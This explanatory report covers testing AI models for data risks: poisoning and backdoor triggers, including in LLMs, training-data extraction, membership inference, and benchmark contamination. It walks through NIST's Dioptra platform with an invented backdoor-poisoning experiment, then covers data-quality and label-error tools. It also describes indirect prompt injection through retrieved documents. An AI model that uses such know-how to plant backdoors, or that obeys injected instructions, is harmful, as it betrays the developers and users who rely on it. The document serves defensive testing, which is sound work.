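# Testing AI models for data-related risks with open-source evaluation tools

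## Data-related risks and the tools that test for them

An AI model learns its behavior from data, so faults in the data can become faults in the model. Someone may have planted harmful examples, or the model may repeat private records from its training data. The data may also be wrong, full of duplicates, or mixed with questions that developers later use to grade the model. Companies, universities and public bodies have released free software that tests for these problems. Some tools work on raw datasets, some on trained models, and some on finished applications.

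### How data enters a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. For a model that detects spam, each example is usually an email labeled "spam" or "not spam". Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, take in data in several stages.

In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. No one can read that much text before training, and usually no single organization controls it. A published dataset may be only a list of web addresses,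 so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next developer downloads.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers written by people. A company that downloads a finished model may fine-tune it again on its own customer emails or medical notes, which is one way private records get into the weights.

Documents can also reach a model while it is in use, without changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the user's question and pastes them into the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to the fact that an LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can work as a command.

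### Poisoning, leakage and poor quality

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real case in which attackers uploaded many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform. The malware classifier at the threat intelligence service VirusTotal, which kept learning from new submissions, began to misclassify that family.

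In *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Anand (2026) distinguishes nontargeted poisoning attacks, which lower a model's overall performance, from targeted ones, which make it produce outputs the attacker has chosen. One kind of targeted attack plants a backdoor, a learned behavior that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. The trigger can be a short phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Anand mentions a joint study in which just 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in an LLM.

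Models can also leak their training data. Given the opening words of a passage from that data, an LLM may complete the passage with a real person's phone number. Getting a model to output its training data in this way is called extraction. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but that can still be harmful. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

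Poor-quality data can harm a model even when nobody has tampered with it. If a tenth of the cat pictures in a dataset are labeled "dog", the model learns a wrong rule from them. If one news article appears 5,000 times because many websites copied it, that article gets far more weight in training than it should. Duplicates also matter for privacy because models tend to memorize data that is repeated often.

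One kind of quality problem causes endless confusion over words. Contamination means that test questions or answers are present in the training data, so that the model's score partly measures memory. Many practitioners call this "data leakage" too. But the two problems differ in what moves and who suffers: in training-data leakage, information about the data gets out of the model and harms the people or companies it concerns; in contamination, the test gets into the training set and misleads whoever relies on the score. The word "leakage" below never refers to contamination. (The methods do overlap, because asking whether a model trained on a test question is a form of membership inference.)

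### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

The usual vocabulary for attacks on AI systems comes from the March 2025 edition of the NIST reference, AI 100-2 E2025, by Vassilev and colleagues. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides attacks on predictive models into three broad classes.

**Evasion** attacks change the input to a trained model to make the model err. For example, researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision system classifies them as speed limit signs. These attacks don't change the training data, so evasion is mostly a separate subject.

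**Poisoning** attacks interfere with training. Most do this by tampering with the data, but an attacker who controls the weights can also modify the model directly, which the taxonomy lists as model poisoning. Backdoor attacks involve both poisoning and evasion, because the attacker has to plant examples during training and present the trigger later.

**Privacy** attacks extract confidential information. They include membership inference; data reconstruction, which recovers the content of records; and property inference, which recovers facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of records from one demographic group. Model extraction, which uses queries to steal a model's design or weights, is also a privacy attack but does not concern data.

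For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy still includes poisoning and adds attacks through prompts. The important prompt attack for data is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the application later retrieves, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly.

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. A test plan that follows it line by line will therefore miss mislabeled pictures, copied articles and accidental contamination. The next edition is unlikely to shift the emphasis toward these problems, since the draft released on November 9, 2026 focuses on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools (NIST, 2026). Comments on the draft close on December 18.

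### Four numbers that most tests report

In this example, an image classifier has a backdoor that makes it answer "truck" when a picture contains a small yellow square. A tester has 1,000 ordinary pictures and 200 with the square. None of them shows a truck. The tester also has a detector, a separate program meant to flag pictures that contain a trigger. The counts below are invented.

| | Total | Model gives the correct label | Model answers "truck" | Detector flags the picture |
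|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1,000 | 940 | 10 | 30 |
| Pictures with the trigger | 200 | 14 | 180 | 150 |

- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs: 940 / 1,000 = 94%.
- Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- True positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 150 / 200 = 75%.
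- False positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake: 30 / 1,000 = 3%.

The first two numbers describe the model and the last two describe the detector. No picture shows a real truck, so correct answers are not counted as successful attacks. The model labeled 10 of the ordinary pictures "truck", which gives a baseline of 1%, so the 90% rate is clearly not due to chance.

A clean accuracy of 94% would look fine to a developer who didn't know about the yellow square. According to OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, developers can look for poisoning by validating the model on a test set of expected inputs and outputs. This is one of the most common checks, and it works when poisoning degrades the whole model. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal such attacks.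 But the check does little against a backdoor, because the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

A low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms when poisoned items are rare. If a detector with a 75% true positive rate and a 3% false positive rate checks a million items, 100 of them poisoned, it flags 75 poisoned items and 29,997 harmless ones, or about 400 false alarms for each real find. Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes how the true positive rate rises as the tester tolerates more false positives; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can mislead because it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to accept in practice. The true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, is often more informative.

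An LLM can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so OWASP recommends repeating each test and reporting how often an attack works, rather than a single pass or fail.

### What a tester can do with different access

The NIST taxonomy describes access from the attacker's side. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Testers face the same limits, but it helps them to treat the dataset and the weights separately, because they often have only one of the two. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are frequently released without their training data.

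A tester who has the dataset can search it for duplicates, wrong labels, personal details and test questions, and can compare its files with cryptographic fingerprints if the publisher provides them. The tester cannot tell from the dataset alone what a particular model learned from it. A tester who can also train models has stronger options, such as inserting made-up records, called canaries, into the training data and later measuring how much the model remembers of them.

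A tester who has the model's weights can run the model as often as the hardware allows, measure exactly how well it predicts any given text, and inspect its internal activity. Some methods use the weights to find a backdoor trigger by searching for a small change to the input that reliably forces one answer.

A tester who can only query a model sees what a customer sees. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability of each token, which makes membership inference much easier. Vassilev and colleagues list withholding probabilities and capping the number of queries among the defenses against attack, but both measures hinder an outside tester as much as an attacker.

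| Risk | Dataset | Weights | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | Yes: look for suspicious examples | Yes: search for triggers | Weak: try suspected triggers |
| Extraction of training data | Partly: find sensitive text that could leak | Yes | Yes, but proof needs a copy of the original text |
| Membership inference | Supplies the right answers for grading the test | Yes | Partly: better with probabilities |
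| Wrong labels and duplicates | Yes | Indirectly, through the model's errors | Indirectly, through the model's errors |
| Contamination | Yes: search for the test questions | Partly: statistical signs | Partly: weaker signs |
| Planted or leaking documents in an application | Yes, with access to the document collection | No: the documents are not in the weights | Yes, through the application |

A test can also combine levels. Membership inference uses the weights to guess whether each record was in the training data, and counting the correct guesses requires the true list of training records.

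### Kinds of tool

In this field, "tool" can mean a library, a scanner or a benchmark, among other things. A library supplies individual methods that programmers call from their own code. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), from IBM Research and the Linux Foundation, covers a broad range of methods, while TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter offer membership inference. A scanner runs a ready-made set of checks and returns a list of findings; garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, does this for LLMs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be given the same test. AgentDojo, for example, measures how often an AI agent can be hijacked by instructions hidden in data from the tools it calls.

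A testing platform organizes, runs and records many tests. Platforms are useful because the number of combinations to test grows quickly, and five attacks, four defenses, three models and three datasets make 180. NIST's *Motivation* gives this growth as a reason for building its platform, Dioptra. The categories of tools overlap. For example, Microsoft's PyRIT, which helps testers automate attacks on generative models, falls somewhere between a library and a scanner.

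Few general security tools focus on data. OWASP reviewed ten open-source tools, using information as of September 2024, and marked which threats each one covers. It marked none as covering training data poisoning or training data leaks, and only ART as covering membership inference. Labeling partly explains the gap, since OWASP's definition of model poisoning includes manipulated data, and it marked three of the tools as covering that threat. The review is also more than two years old. Still, a clean result from a popular LLM scanner does not necessarily mean that the scanner tested for any of these risks.

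Anyone can read an open-source tool's code to see what its scores measure, and another team can repeat a test with the same version and settings. Testers can also run the tool on their own machines, which is important when the test material is a set of patient records that must not go to an outside service.

Releasing a tool as open source does not guarantee that anyone maintains the code. At the time of the OWASP review, one of the ten tools, Prompt Fuzzer, had not been updated for months. The label "open source" also needs checking. Most of Promptfoo carried a permissive license, but the directory with its attack tests was proprietary.

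Validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, is the harder problem. OWASP rates the tools on popularity, community support, scalability and ease of integration, none of which measures how many real problems a tool finds. OWASP also warns that such tools often rely on published attacks and may miss new ones. The research behind the tools has a similar weakness. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defenses against evasion and poisoning are routinely impossible to compare because papers use different assumptions and methods. They add that new defenses often look very strong until someone tries an attack the designers had not foreseen.

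## How the Dioptra platform runs a test

If two teams test the same defense with different data, settings or code versions and keep no full record of them, their results can't be compared. A testing platform keeps these records, which programmers would have to keep themselves if they used a library. NIST's platform, Dioptra, is a clear example of what a platform adds, because its users write or import almost all of the testing code.

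### From security testbed to version 1.1

Dioptra began as a tool for security researchers. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a modular testbed in which researchers could easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses. Open-source development started in 2022, a NIST spokesperson told SC Media (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*). The software stayed in preliminary "alpha" until July 26, 2024, when version 1.0 added a web interface, user logins and a record of where every element of an experiment came from.

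Dioptra version 1.1.0 was released on PyPI, the public index of Python software, on February 19, 2026, and was still the newest version there in May (PyPI, 2026). It lists 12 authors, five with NIST email addresses and seven with addresses at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. With this version, Dioptra's one-line description changed from an environment for "Machine Learning Security researchers" to a platform for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, which in NIST's usage covers safety, privacy and fairness as well as security.

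In July 2026, NIST unveiled a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Dioptra instead runs whatever tests its users give it.

### The steps of a run

To find out how easily an attacker could plant the yellow-square backdoor, which makes an image classifier answer "truck", a tester has to poison some training pictures, train a model on them and measure the result. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* divides such a run into five steps: write functions in Python, register them in a plugin, define an entrypoint, attach the entrypoint to an experiment, and run a job.

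The tester might write four functions. The first adds the yellow square to a chosen share of the training pictures and changes their labels to "truck". The second trains a model, the third collects the model's answers on test pictures, and the fourth computes clean accuracy and attack success rate. In Dioptra, a registered function is called a task, and a plugin is a collection of Python files that contains tasks. The tester declares the type of each task's inputs and outputs, such as a whole number, a table of data or a model.

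An entrypoint is a reusable template that chains tasks together. Its parameters are settings that the user chooses for each run, such as the share of pictures to poison. It can also accept files from earlier runs. Its main part is the task graph, a short text file that lists each step, the task it calls and the inputs it needs. A separate graph specifies which results to save and how, so the computing code doesn't have to handle storage.

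Dioptra determines the order of the steps from their inputs. In the sample file in NIST's *Task Graph*, five steps set a random seed, train a model, retrain it as a defense, collect predictions and compute metrics. The file lists the prediction step before the defense step, but Dioptra runs the defense step first because the prediction step uses the retrained model.

The random seed is an exception. It is a starting number that fixes all the "random" choices in a run, such as the order in which the model processes the pictures. The step that sets the seed produces nothing that other steps take as input, so Dioptra can't infer that it must come first. The sample file therefore lists this dependency explicitly. If a tester left out that line, training could start before the seed was set, and a second run might produce a different model.

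An experiment groups related jobs and lists the entrypoints that users may run in it. A job is one run of an entrypoint with particular parameter values. The user chooses a queue when submitting a job, and a worker watching that queue claims the job. A worker is an isolated software environment with the packages that the tasks need. NIST's *Queues and Workers* explains that each worker watches only one queue, but several workers can watch the same one. A tester with four machines can therefore run four jobs at once by putting a worker on each.

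While the job runs, the worker records metrics and log messages. A metric is a number attached to a step, such as the training accuracy after each pass through the data. Dioptra can also save objects as files, called artifacts. The most useful artifact is usually the trained model, because a later job can load it instead of training it again.

### Snapshots and type checks

Suppose the tester runs a job on Monday, then edits the poisoning function on Tuesday to make the yellow square larger. In an ordinary folder of scripts, the code would no longer match Monday's result. Dioptra keeps the earlier code in snapshots, which are saved versions of a plugin, entrypoint or other component. Anyone can later trace Monday's result by retrieving the job's snapshots, parameters, metrics and logs. According to NIST's *Artifacts*, each artifact, or saved file, also stays linked to the version of the code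 that saved it, and Dioptra uses that version to load it.

Type checking catches some mistakes before a job starts. In the example from NIST's *Entrypoints*, a user passes a piece of text to a task that expects a table of data, and Dioptra flags the mismatch. Without the check, the job might train a model for six hours and then crash in the last step.

But the check can't catch a mix-up between data of the same type. The ordinary test pictures and the ones with the yellow square would normally have the same type. If a tester swapped them by accident, Dioptra would accept the graph and the job would finish, but it would measure the attack success rate on pictures without the trigger. Dioptra lets users define their own types, so a tester could register the two sets of pictures as different types.

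The snapshots do not capture every cause of variation. If a task reads pictures from an ordinary folder and someone replaces a file there, rerunning the old code will not reproduce the old result. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset with each job would at least reveal the change. Graphics processors (GPUs) can also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and can produce a slightly different model even with the same seed. Snapshots also preserve bugs, so rerunning a test can reproduce a wrong result.

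### A poisoning experiment with 72 jobs

A larger version of the yellow-square test shows why a tester would bother with all this machinery. The classifier learns from 50,000 pictures, and the tester varies four things:

- the poisoned share of the training pictures: 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 5%, which is 0, 50, 500 or 2,500 pictures
- the model design: small or large
- the defense: none, a filter that removes suspicious pictures before training, or fine-tuning on a few thousand trusted pictures after training
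- the random seed: 1, 2 or 3, which also decides which pictures the tester poisons

There are 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, and each one is a job. The steps differ between defenses, so the tester writes one entrypoint for each of the three defenses. The poisoned share, model design and seed are parameters, so each entrypoint runs 24 times.

Dioptra has a Python client, a package for controlling the platform from a script, so users don't have to fill in a web form 72 times. NIST's *Experiments Client Methods* documents the command that submits a job, and a script can call this command in a loop over all the settings.

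The fine-tuning jobs can start from the 24 saved undefended models, but the filter jobs have to train from the beginning because the filter changes the training data. The experiment therefore needs 48 full training runs and 24 short ones, instead of 72 full ones. The tester has to submit the undefended jobs first and wait for their artifacts before submitting the fine-tuning jobs.

Afterwards the script reads back the parameters and metrics of each job, giving the tester a table with 72 rows. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* shows that if a calculation fails and produces "not a number", the client returns that value as the text "nan". A script that converts it back and includes it in an average will get "not a number" for the average too, so the tester should look for failed jobs first.

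Averaging over the three seeds leaves 24 results. The numbers in the table below are invented. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the clean accuracy in brackets.

| Poisoned share | Model | No defense | Filter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Small | 1% (94%) | 1% (93%) | 1% (92%) |
| 0% | Large | 1% (96%) | 1% (95%) | 1% (94%) |
| 0.1% | Small | 38% (94%) | 35% (93%) | 9% (92%) |
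| 0.1% | Large | 72% (96%) | 70% (95%) | 31% (94%) |
| 1% | Small | 91% (94%) | 12% (93%) | 24% (92%) |
| 1% | Large | 97% (96%) | 64% (95%) | 58% (94%) |
| 5% | Small | 99% (93%) | 3% (92%) | 57% (91%) |
| 5% | Large | 100% (95%) | 5% (94%) | 83% (93%) |

The tester should start with the rows with no poisoning, which give the baseline. Models without a backdoor still classify 1% of the pictures with a yellow square as "truck". If this number were 30%, the tester should suspect a bug, or that the square makes any picture look like a truck to the model. The same rows show that, when there is no attack, the filter lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point and fine-tuning lowers it by two.

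Without a defense, the attack success rate on the small model rises from 1% to 99% as the share of poisoned data grows, while the model's accuracy on clean data falls by only one percentage point.

The better defense depends on how many pictures the attacker poisons. When 5% of the pictures are poisoned, the filter cuts the small model's attack success rate from 99% to 3%, while fine-tuning only cuts it to 57%. At 0.1%, the filter barely helps and fine-tuning brings the rate down to 9%, possibly because the filter looks for groups of unusual pictures and 50 are too few to stand out. A tester who had tried only the 5% attack would have picked a defense that fails against an attacker who poisons fewer pictures. At 1%, the filter does better than fine-tuning on the small model and slightly worse on the large one.

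These averages can hide large differences between seeds. Suppose the small model with 0.1% poisoning and no defense had attack success rates of 4%, 21% and 89% for the three seeds. The average is 38%, but none of the three trained models is close to that. Someone deciding whether the system is safe to use should care more about the 89% than the average.

With the filter, the same three seeds give 6%, 17% and 82%, an average of 35%. Jobs with the same seed have the same poisoned pictures before filtering, so it is best to compare them in pairs. The filter changed the rate by +2, −4 and −7 points. Three pairs are too few to tell a small benefit from no benefit, and a benefit this small would hardly matter. The six-point gap between the filter and fine-tuning for the large model at 1% needs the same check before anyone relies on it.

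### The "combinatorial explosion"

Testing a second dataset would double the experiment to 144 jobs, and trying three kinds of trigger on both datasets would bring it to 432. Dioptra is meant to handle this growth, which NIST calls a "combinatorial explosion". Researchers have mostly evaluated defenses under a narrow range of conditions. The reversal between the filter and fine-tuning illustrates why a claim that a defense works in general has to hold for other attacks, models and datasets.

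Dioptra makes each combination easier to set up. To add a fourth defense, the tester writes one new task and an entrypoint that reuses the existing tasks for poisoning, training and scoring. The comparison is also fairer, since every defense is tested against the same attack code. But Dioptra doesn't reduce the number of combinations, so the computer still has to do all the training.

Testers therefore have to choose which combinations matter. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*, an article on a 2022 presentation of Dioptra, reports that NIST advises researchers to write down their assumptions about threats and about how they will use the model, identify the relevant attacks, and choose metrics for the most serious risks. A factory that trains a classifier only on pictures from its own locked cameras, for example, could reasonably spend less time on attacks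 that start with a public upload. NIST also suggests asking whether the product needs machine learning at all.

Even a large grid tests only the attacks included in it. If all 432 jobs use visible squares as triggers, the results give little information about a trigger that changes the whole picture too faintly for people to see, and running more jobs of the same kind won't help.

### Developers, buyers and auditors

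NIST's project summary, *Dioptra*, lists three groups who might test models with the platform: developers throughout development, buyers or evaluation labs when an organization acquires a model, and auditors checking compliance. It also suggests using the platform for research, for public challenges where all participants share it, and for red-teaming, where a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* reports that NIST hoped, when it announced version 1.0, that government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses would use the tool to check developers' claims.

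How much each group can do depends on its access. A developer has the training data and can run all 72 jobs. A buyer usually gets a finished model, so it can't run the poisoning and training steps. If the vendor provides the weights, the buyer can still load the model and measure its accuracy on the buyer's own pictures, with and without suspected triggers. If the vendor offers only an online service, the buyer can write a task that sends pictures to the service and records the answers.

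An auditor could ask the developer for the plugins, entrypoints, parameters and data as well as a written report. With these, the auditor can rerun some of the jobs on a separate installation and see whether the numbers match. This tests whether the developer reported the results honestly, but not whether it chose the right attacks, so the auditor would want to add others.

Sharing one installation is harder. Dioptra has user logins, but NIST's *Dioptra Components* describes only a single "public" group of users so far. The summary of version 1.1.0 still lists access controls as "coming soon", as does *Dioptra Test Platform*, a 2024 entry in the US government's data catalog. Until those controls are available, a hospital that tests models on patient records would be wise to give each team its own installation.

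### Language models and other limits

Dioptra runs only Python code. This is rarely a serious obstacle, because most machine learning research uses Python and a Python function can call programs written in other languages. The bigger limitation is that users have to write or import the attacks, defenses and metrics themselves. The standard workers come with the ART library installed, so a tester can wrap one of ART's methods in a task instead of programming it from scratch. The tester still has to choose the method's settings and understand what it measures.

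Hardware may also be a problem. Dioptra can run on a laptop, but NIST's *Architecture Overview* warns that this strongly limits computation. SC Media reported that when version 1.0 came out, the developers had officially tested the design on an NVIDIA server with four GPUs. The two workers that Dioptra sets up by default use only CPUs, so a tester would want to enable the GPU versions for the 72-job experiment.

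NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers. The main example in its documentation is still about predictive models, and the sample experiments use pictures and audio. This focus doesn't quite match the 2024 announcement, in which NIST presented Dioptra and new guidance together as help with risks from generative AI.

The documentation offers little beyond general building blocks for testing large language models. No title in the table of contents of NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* mentions language models. The standard workers contain ART and either TensorFlow or PyTorch, two widely used packages for building models. Users who need other packages can create a custom worker from a template. NIST's *Custom Worker Template Reference* uses "My NLP Worker" (NLP is natural language processing) as a sample name, so NIST evidently expects some users to work with text.

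A tester who suspects that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor in an LLM could build the test from these blocks. The custom worker would need a package for running the model and enough memory to hold it. One task would load the model, another would prepare pairs of prompts with and without the phrase, a third would collect several answers to each prompt, and a fourth would count how often the planted behavior appears. Dioptra would check the types, queue the jobs and keep the records. The tester would still have to do the hard parts, which are writing the prompts and deciding what counts as the planted behavior. Someone who tests only chatbots would probably get started faster with Inspect or Project Moonshot, two open-source tools made for evaluating language models.

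Published studies that report results from Dioptra are hard to find, even though the code has been public for years. Companies and agencies may well use it without publishing anything, but there is little outside evidence on how much time it saves, how well it runs thousands of jobs, or whether other teams manage to reproduce results from it. A developer considering Dioptra could run a small experiment once with the platform and once with plain scripts, to see whether the better records justify the extra setup.

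## Checking a dataset for errors, duplicates and test questions

The easiest tests that Dioptra's users have to supply need only the dataset and assume that nobody has tampered with it. They check for broken records, wrong labels, repeated text, and test questions among the training examples.

### Rules for records and batches

Many errors break rules that are easy to state, such as "every trip has a date", "no fare is negative" or "no field is empty". Great Expectations, an open-source Python library, turns such rules into code. For a rule about individual values, the library checks each row, calculates the share that pass, and accepts the column if that share is high enough. The taxi trip below is invented.

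| Field | Value | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 14, 2018 | Must be present | Pass |
| Passengers | 6 | From 1 to 5 | Fail |
| Fare | $14.50 | Above 0 | Pass |
| Payment type | Prcard | Cash, credit card or no charge | Fail |

A failed check shows only that the rule and the data disagree, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which one to change. *Test an Expectation*, a guide to the Great Expectations library, gives an example using taxi data, where the largest passenger count in a file must be between 4 and 5. The library finds a 6 and returns "false", along with the rule and the observed value. The guide then widens the range to between 1 and 6, and the same file passes. A large taxi can carry six passengers, so the rule was wrong.

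TensorFlow Data Validation, a free tool from Google, can draft rules for checking a dataset, which are tedious to write by hand for 300 columns. It computes statistics on the dataset and infers a schema, a list of the expected fields, their types and their allowed values. In TensorFlow's guide, a later file contains the payment type "Prcard", which is missing from the schema, and the tool reports an unexpected value in under 1% of the examples. If the value is legitimate, the user adds it to the schema. But errors in the first dataset can also end up in the schema, and the tool will then treat them as normal. The guide strongly advises users to review an inferred schema for what the tool missed.

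A batch can be wrong as a whole even if every record obeys the rules. To detect this, the tool compares the share of each value in two datasets and takes the largest difference, known as the L-infinity distance. In TensorFlow's example, the largest difference is in the share of cash payments, which differs by about 4.4 percentage points between the training data and the data the model receives in use. This distance of 0.0436 is above the user's limit of 0.01. The tool can also compare one day's data with the next day's. For numbers such as fares, the user has to choose a different measure. The comparison doesn't show why the data changed. The card readers may have broken, or more customers may now prefer cash.

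In 2026, the analytics company FICO bought Great Expectations' cloud product, which was to close to the public on June 1 (Great Expectations, 2026). The data company Fivetran announced plans to take over the free library and keep it open source (Fivetran, 2026).

### Confident learning

A picture of a cat labelled "dog" passes every rule above, because "dog" is an allowed value. The open-source package cleanlab looks for such errors with a method called confident learning. The method needs only the dataset's labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with almost any classifier. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes it in full.

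The predictions have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each one comes from a model that did not train on that record. The usual way to get them is cross-validation. The tester splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them, predicts the fourth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction. Skipping this step ruins the method. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains that once a model has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label itself, so scores based on its confidence make the training set look clean. (The same paper proposes a way around this, using a pattern in the model's gradients that survives memorization.)

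Suppose a spam filter gives these out-of-sample probabilities for eight emails:

| Email | Given label | Probability of spam | Probability of normal | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | Spam |
| 2 | Spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | Spam |
| 3 | Spam | 0.85 | 0.15 | Spam |
| 4 | Spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | Normal |
| 5 | Normal | 0.10 | 0.90 | Normal |
| 6 | Normal | 0.20 | 0.80 | Normal |
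| 7 | Normal | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 8 | Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | Spam |

The next step is to compute a threshold for each class, which is the model's mean confidence in that class among the examples with that label. For spam it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70. For normal email it is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.55. If an email's probability for a class reaches that class's threshold, that class is its likely label. If more than one class meets this condition, the likely label is the one with the highest probability.

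Email 7 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out. A cruder rule that flags every disagreement between the model and the label would flag it, because the model gives "spam" a slightly higher probability. The thresholds also correct for a model's overconfidence about one class, because that class gets a higher threshold.

Counting the emails gives a table of given labels against likely ones:

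| Given label | Likely spam | Likely normal | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Emails 4 and 8 are the suspected errors. The tester ranks them for review by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label. Email 8 scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 and email 4 scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, so a person should look at email 8 first.

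The table also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. One of the three counted "normal" emails looks like spam, which scales up to 1.33 errors across all four emails labeled "normal". Adding the one error among the spam labels gives 2.33 out of 8, or 29%. Eight emails are far too few for such an estimate, but it would be useful with 80,000.

The probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox". The thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog, and an ideal model would give the picture 0.2 and 0.9. The error can still be found with a real model if its probability for fox is less than 0.4 too high and its probability for dog is less than 0.1 too low.

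The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is often roughly right, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. But people also mislabel blurry pictures more often than sharp ones. A worse problem arises when most labels in a category are wrong in the same way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that the model then learns the wrong convention and predicts it with high confidence. The few correct labels would then look suspicious.

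Cleanlab also changed owners in January 2026, when the recruitment company Handshake acquired it. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) said that the package would remain open source under the permissive Apache license.

### Label errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten datasets that researchers had used for years to compare models. They showed the suspicious examples, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Five workers saw each example. It counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label. Six of the ten results were:

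| Dataset | Content | Examples checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sounds | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Drawings | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples on average, but the figure was 15% in MNIST and 90% in AudioSet, so a tester can't know in advance how many flagged examples in a new dataset will be real errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method with human judgments on CIFAR-10 and found that the two picked out different errors.

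Experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photos to see what the method had missed. They judged that 16% of these photos had a label problem, compared with 41% of the flagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%, which means that confident learning had found less than a third of the errors. Most of the missed errors were mild, however. In 9% of the sampled photos, there were two objects and the label named one of them. The experts preferred a different label for only 3%.

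Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their order on the mislabeled photos alone. On those photos, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th with the corrected labels, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had probably learned to reproduce the labelers' mistakes. If the share of mislabeled photos rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50, so a company using a messier dataset could end up choosing the worse model.

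The way the photos were selected may explain part of this reversal. A ResNet-50 model flagged the suspicious photos, and a photo entered the corrected set only if workers preferred the model's suggested label. This probably favors ResNet-50 and similar models, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd.

### Audits of language model benchmarks

Test sets for LLMs have the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and reported in December 2026 that 63 of 69 disputed questions had wrong answer keys. Those 63 are 1.2% of the questions they used, but this figure isn't directly comparable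 with the 6.49% because Gema and colleagues also counted unclear questions, and comparing models' answers with the key can't reveal errors that the models share.

Error rates differ greatly even within one collection. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) corrected 221 of 4,308 answers in English question sets before translating the sets into Korean. Web Questions had an error rate of 13.4%, partly because the right answers had changed over time. One set of reasoning problems had a single error in 1,000.

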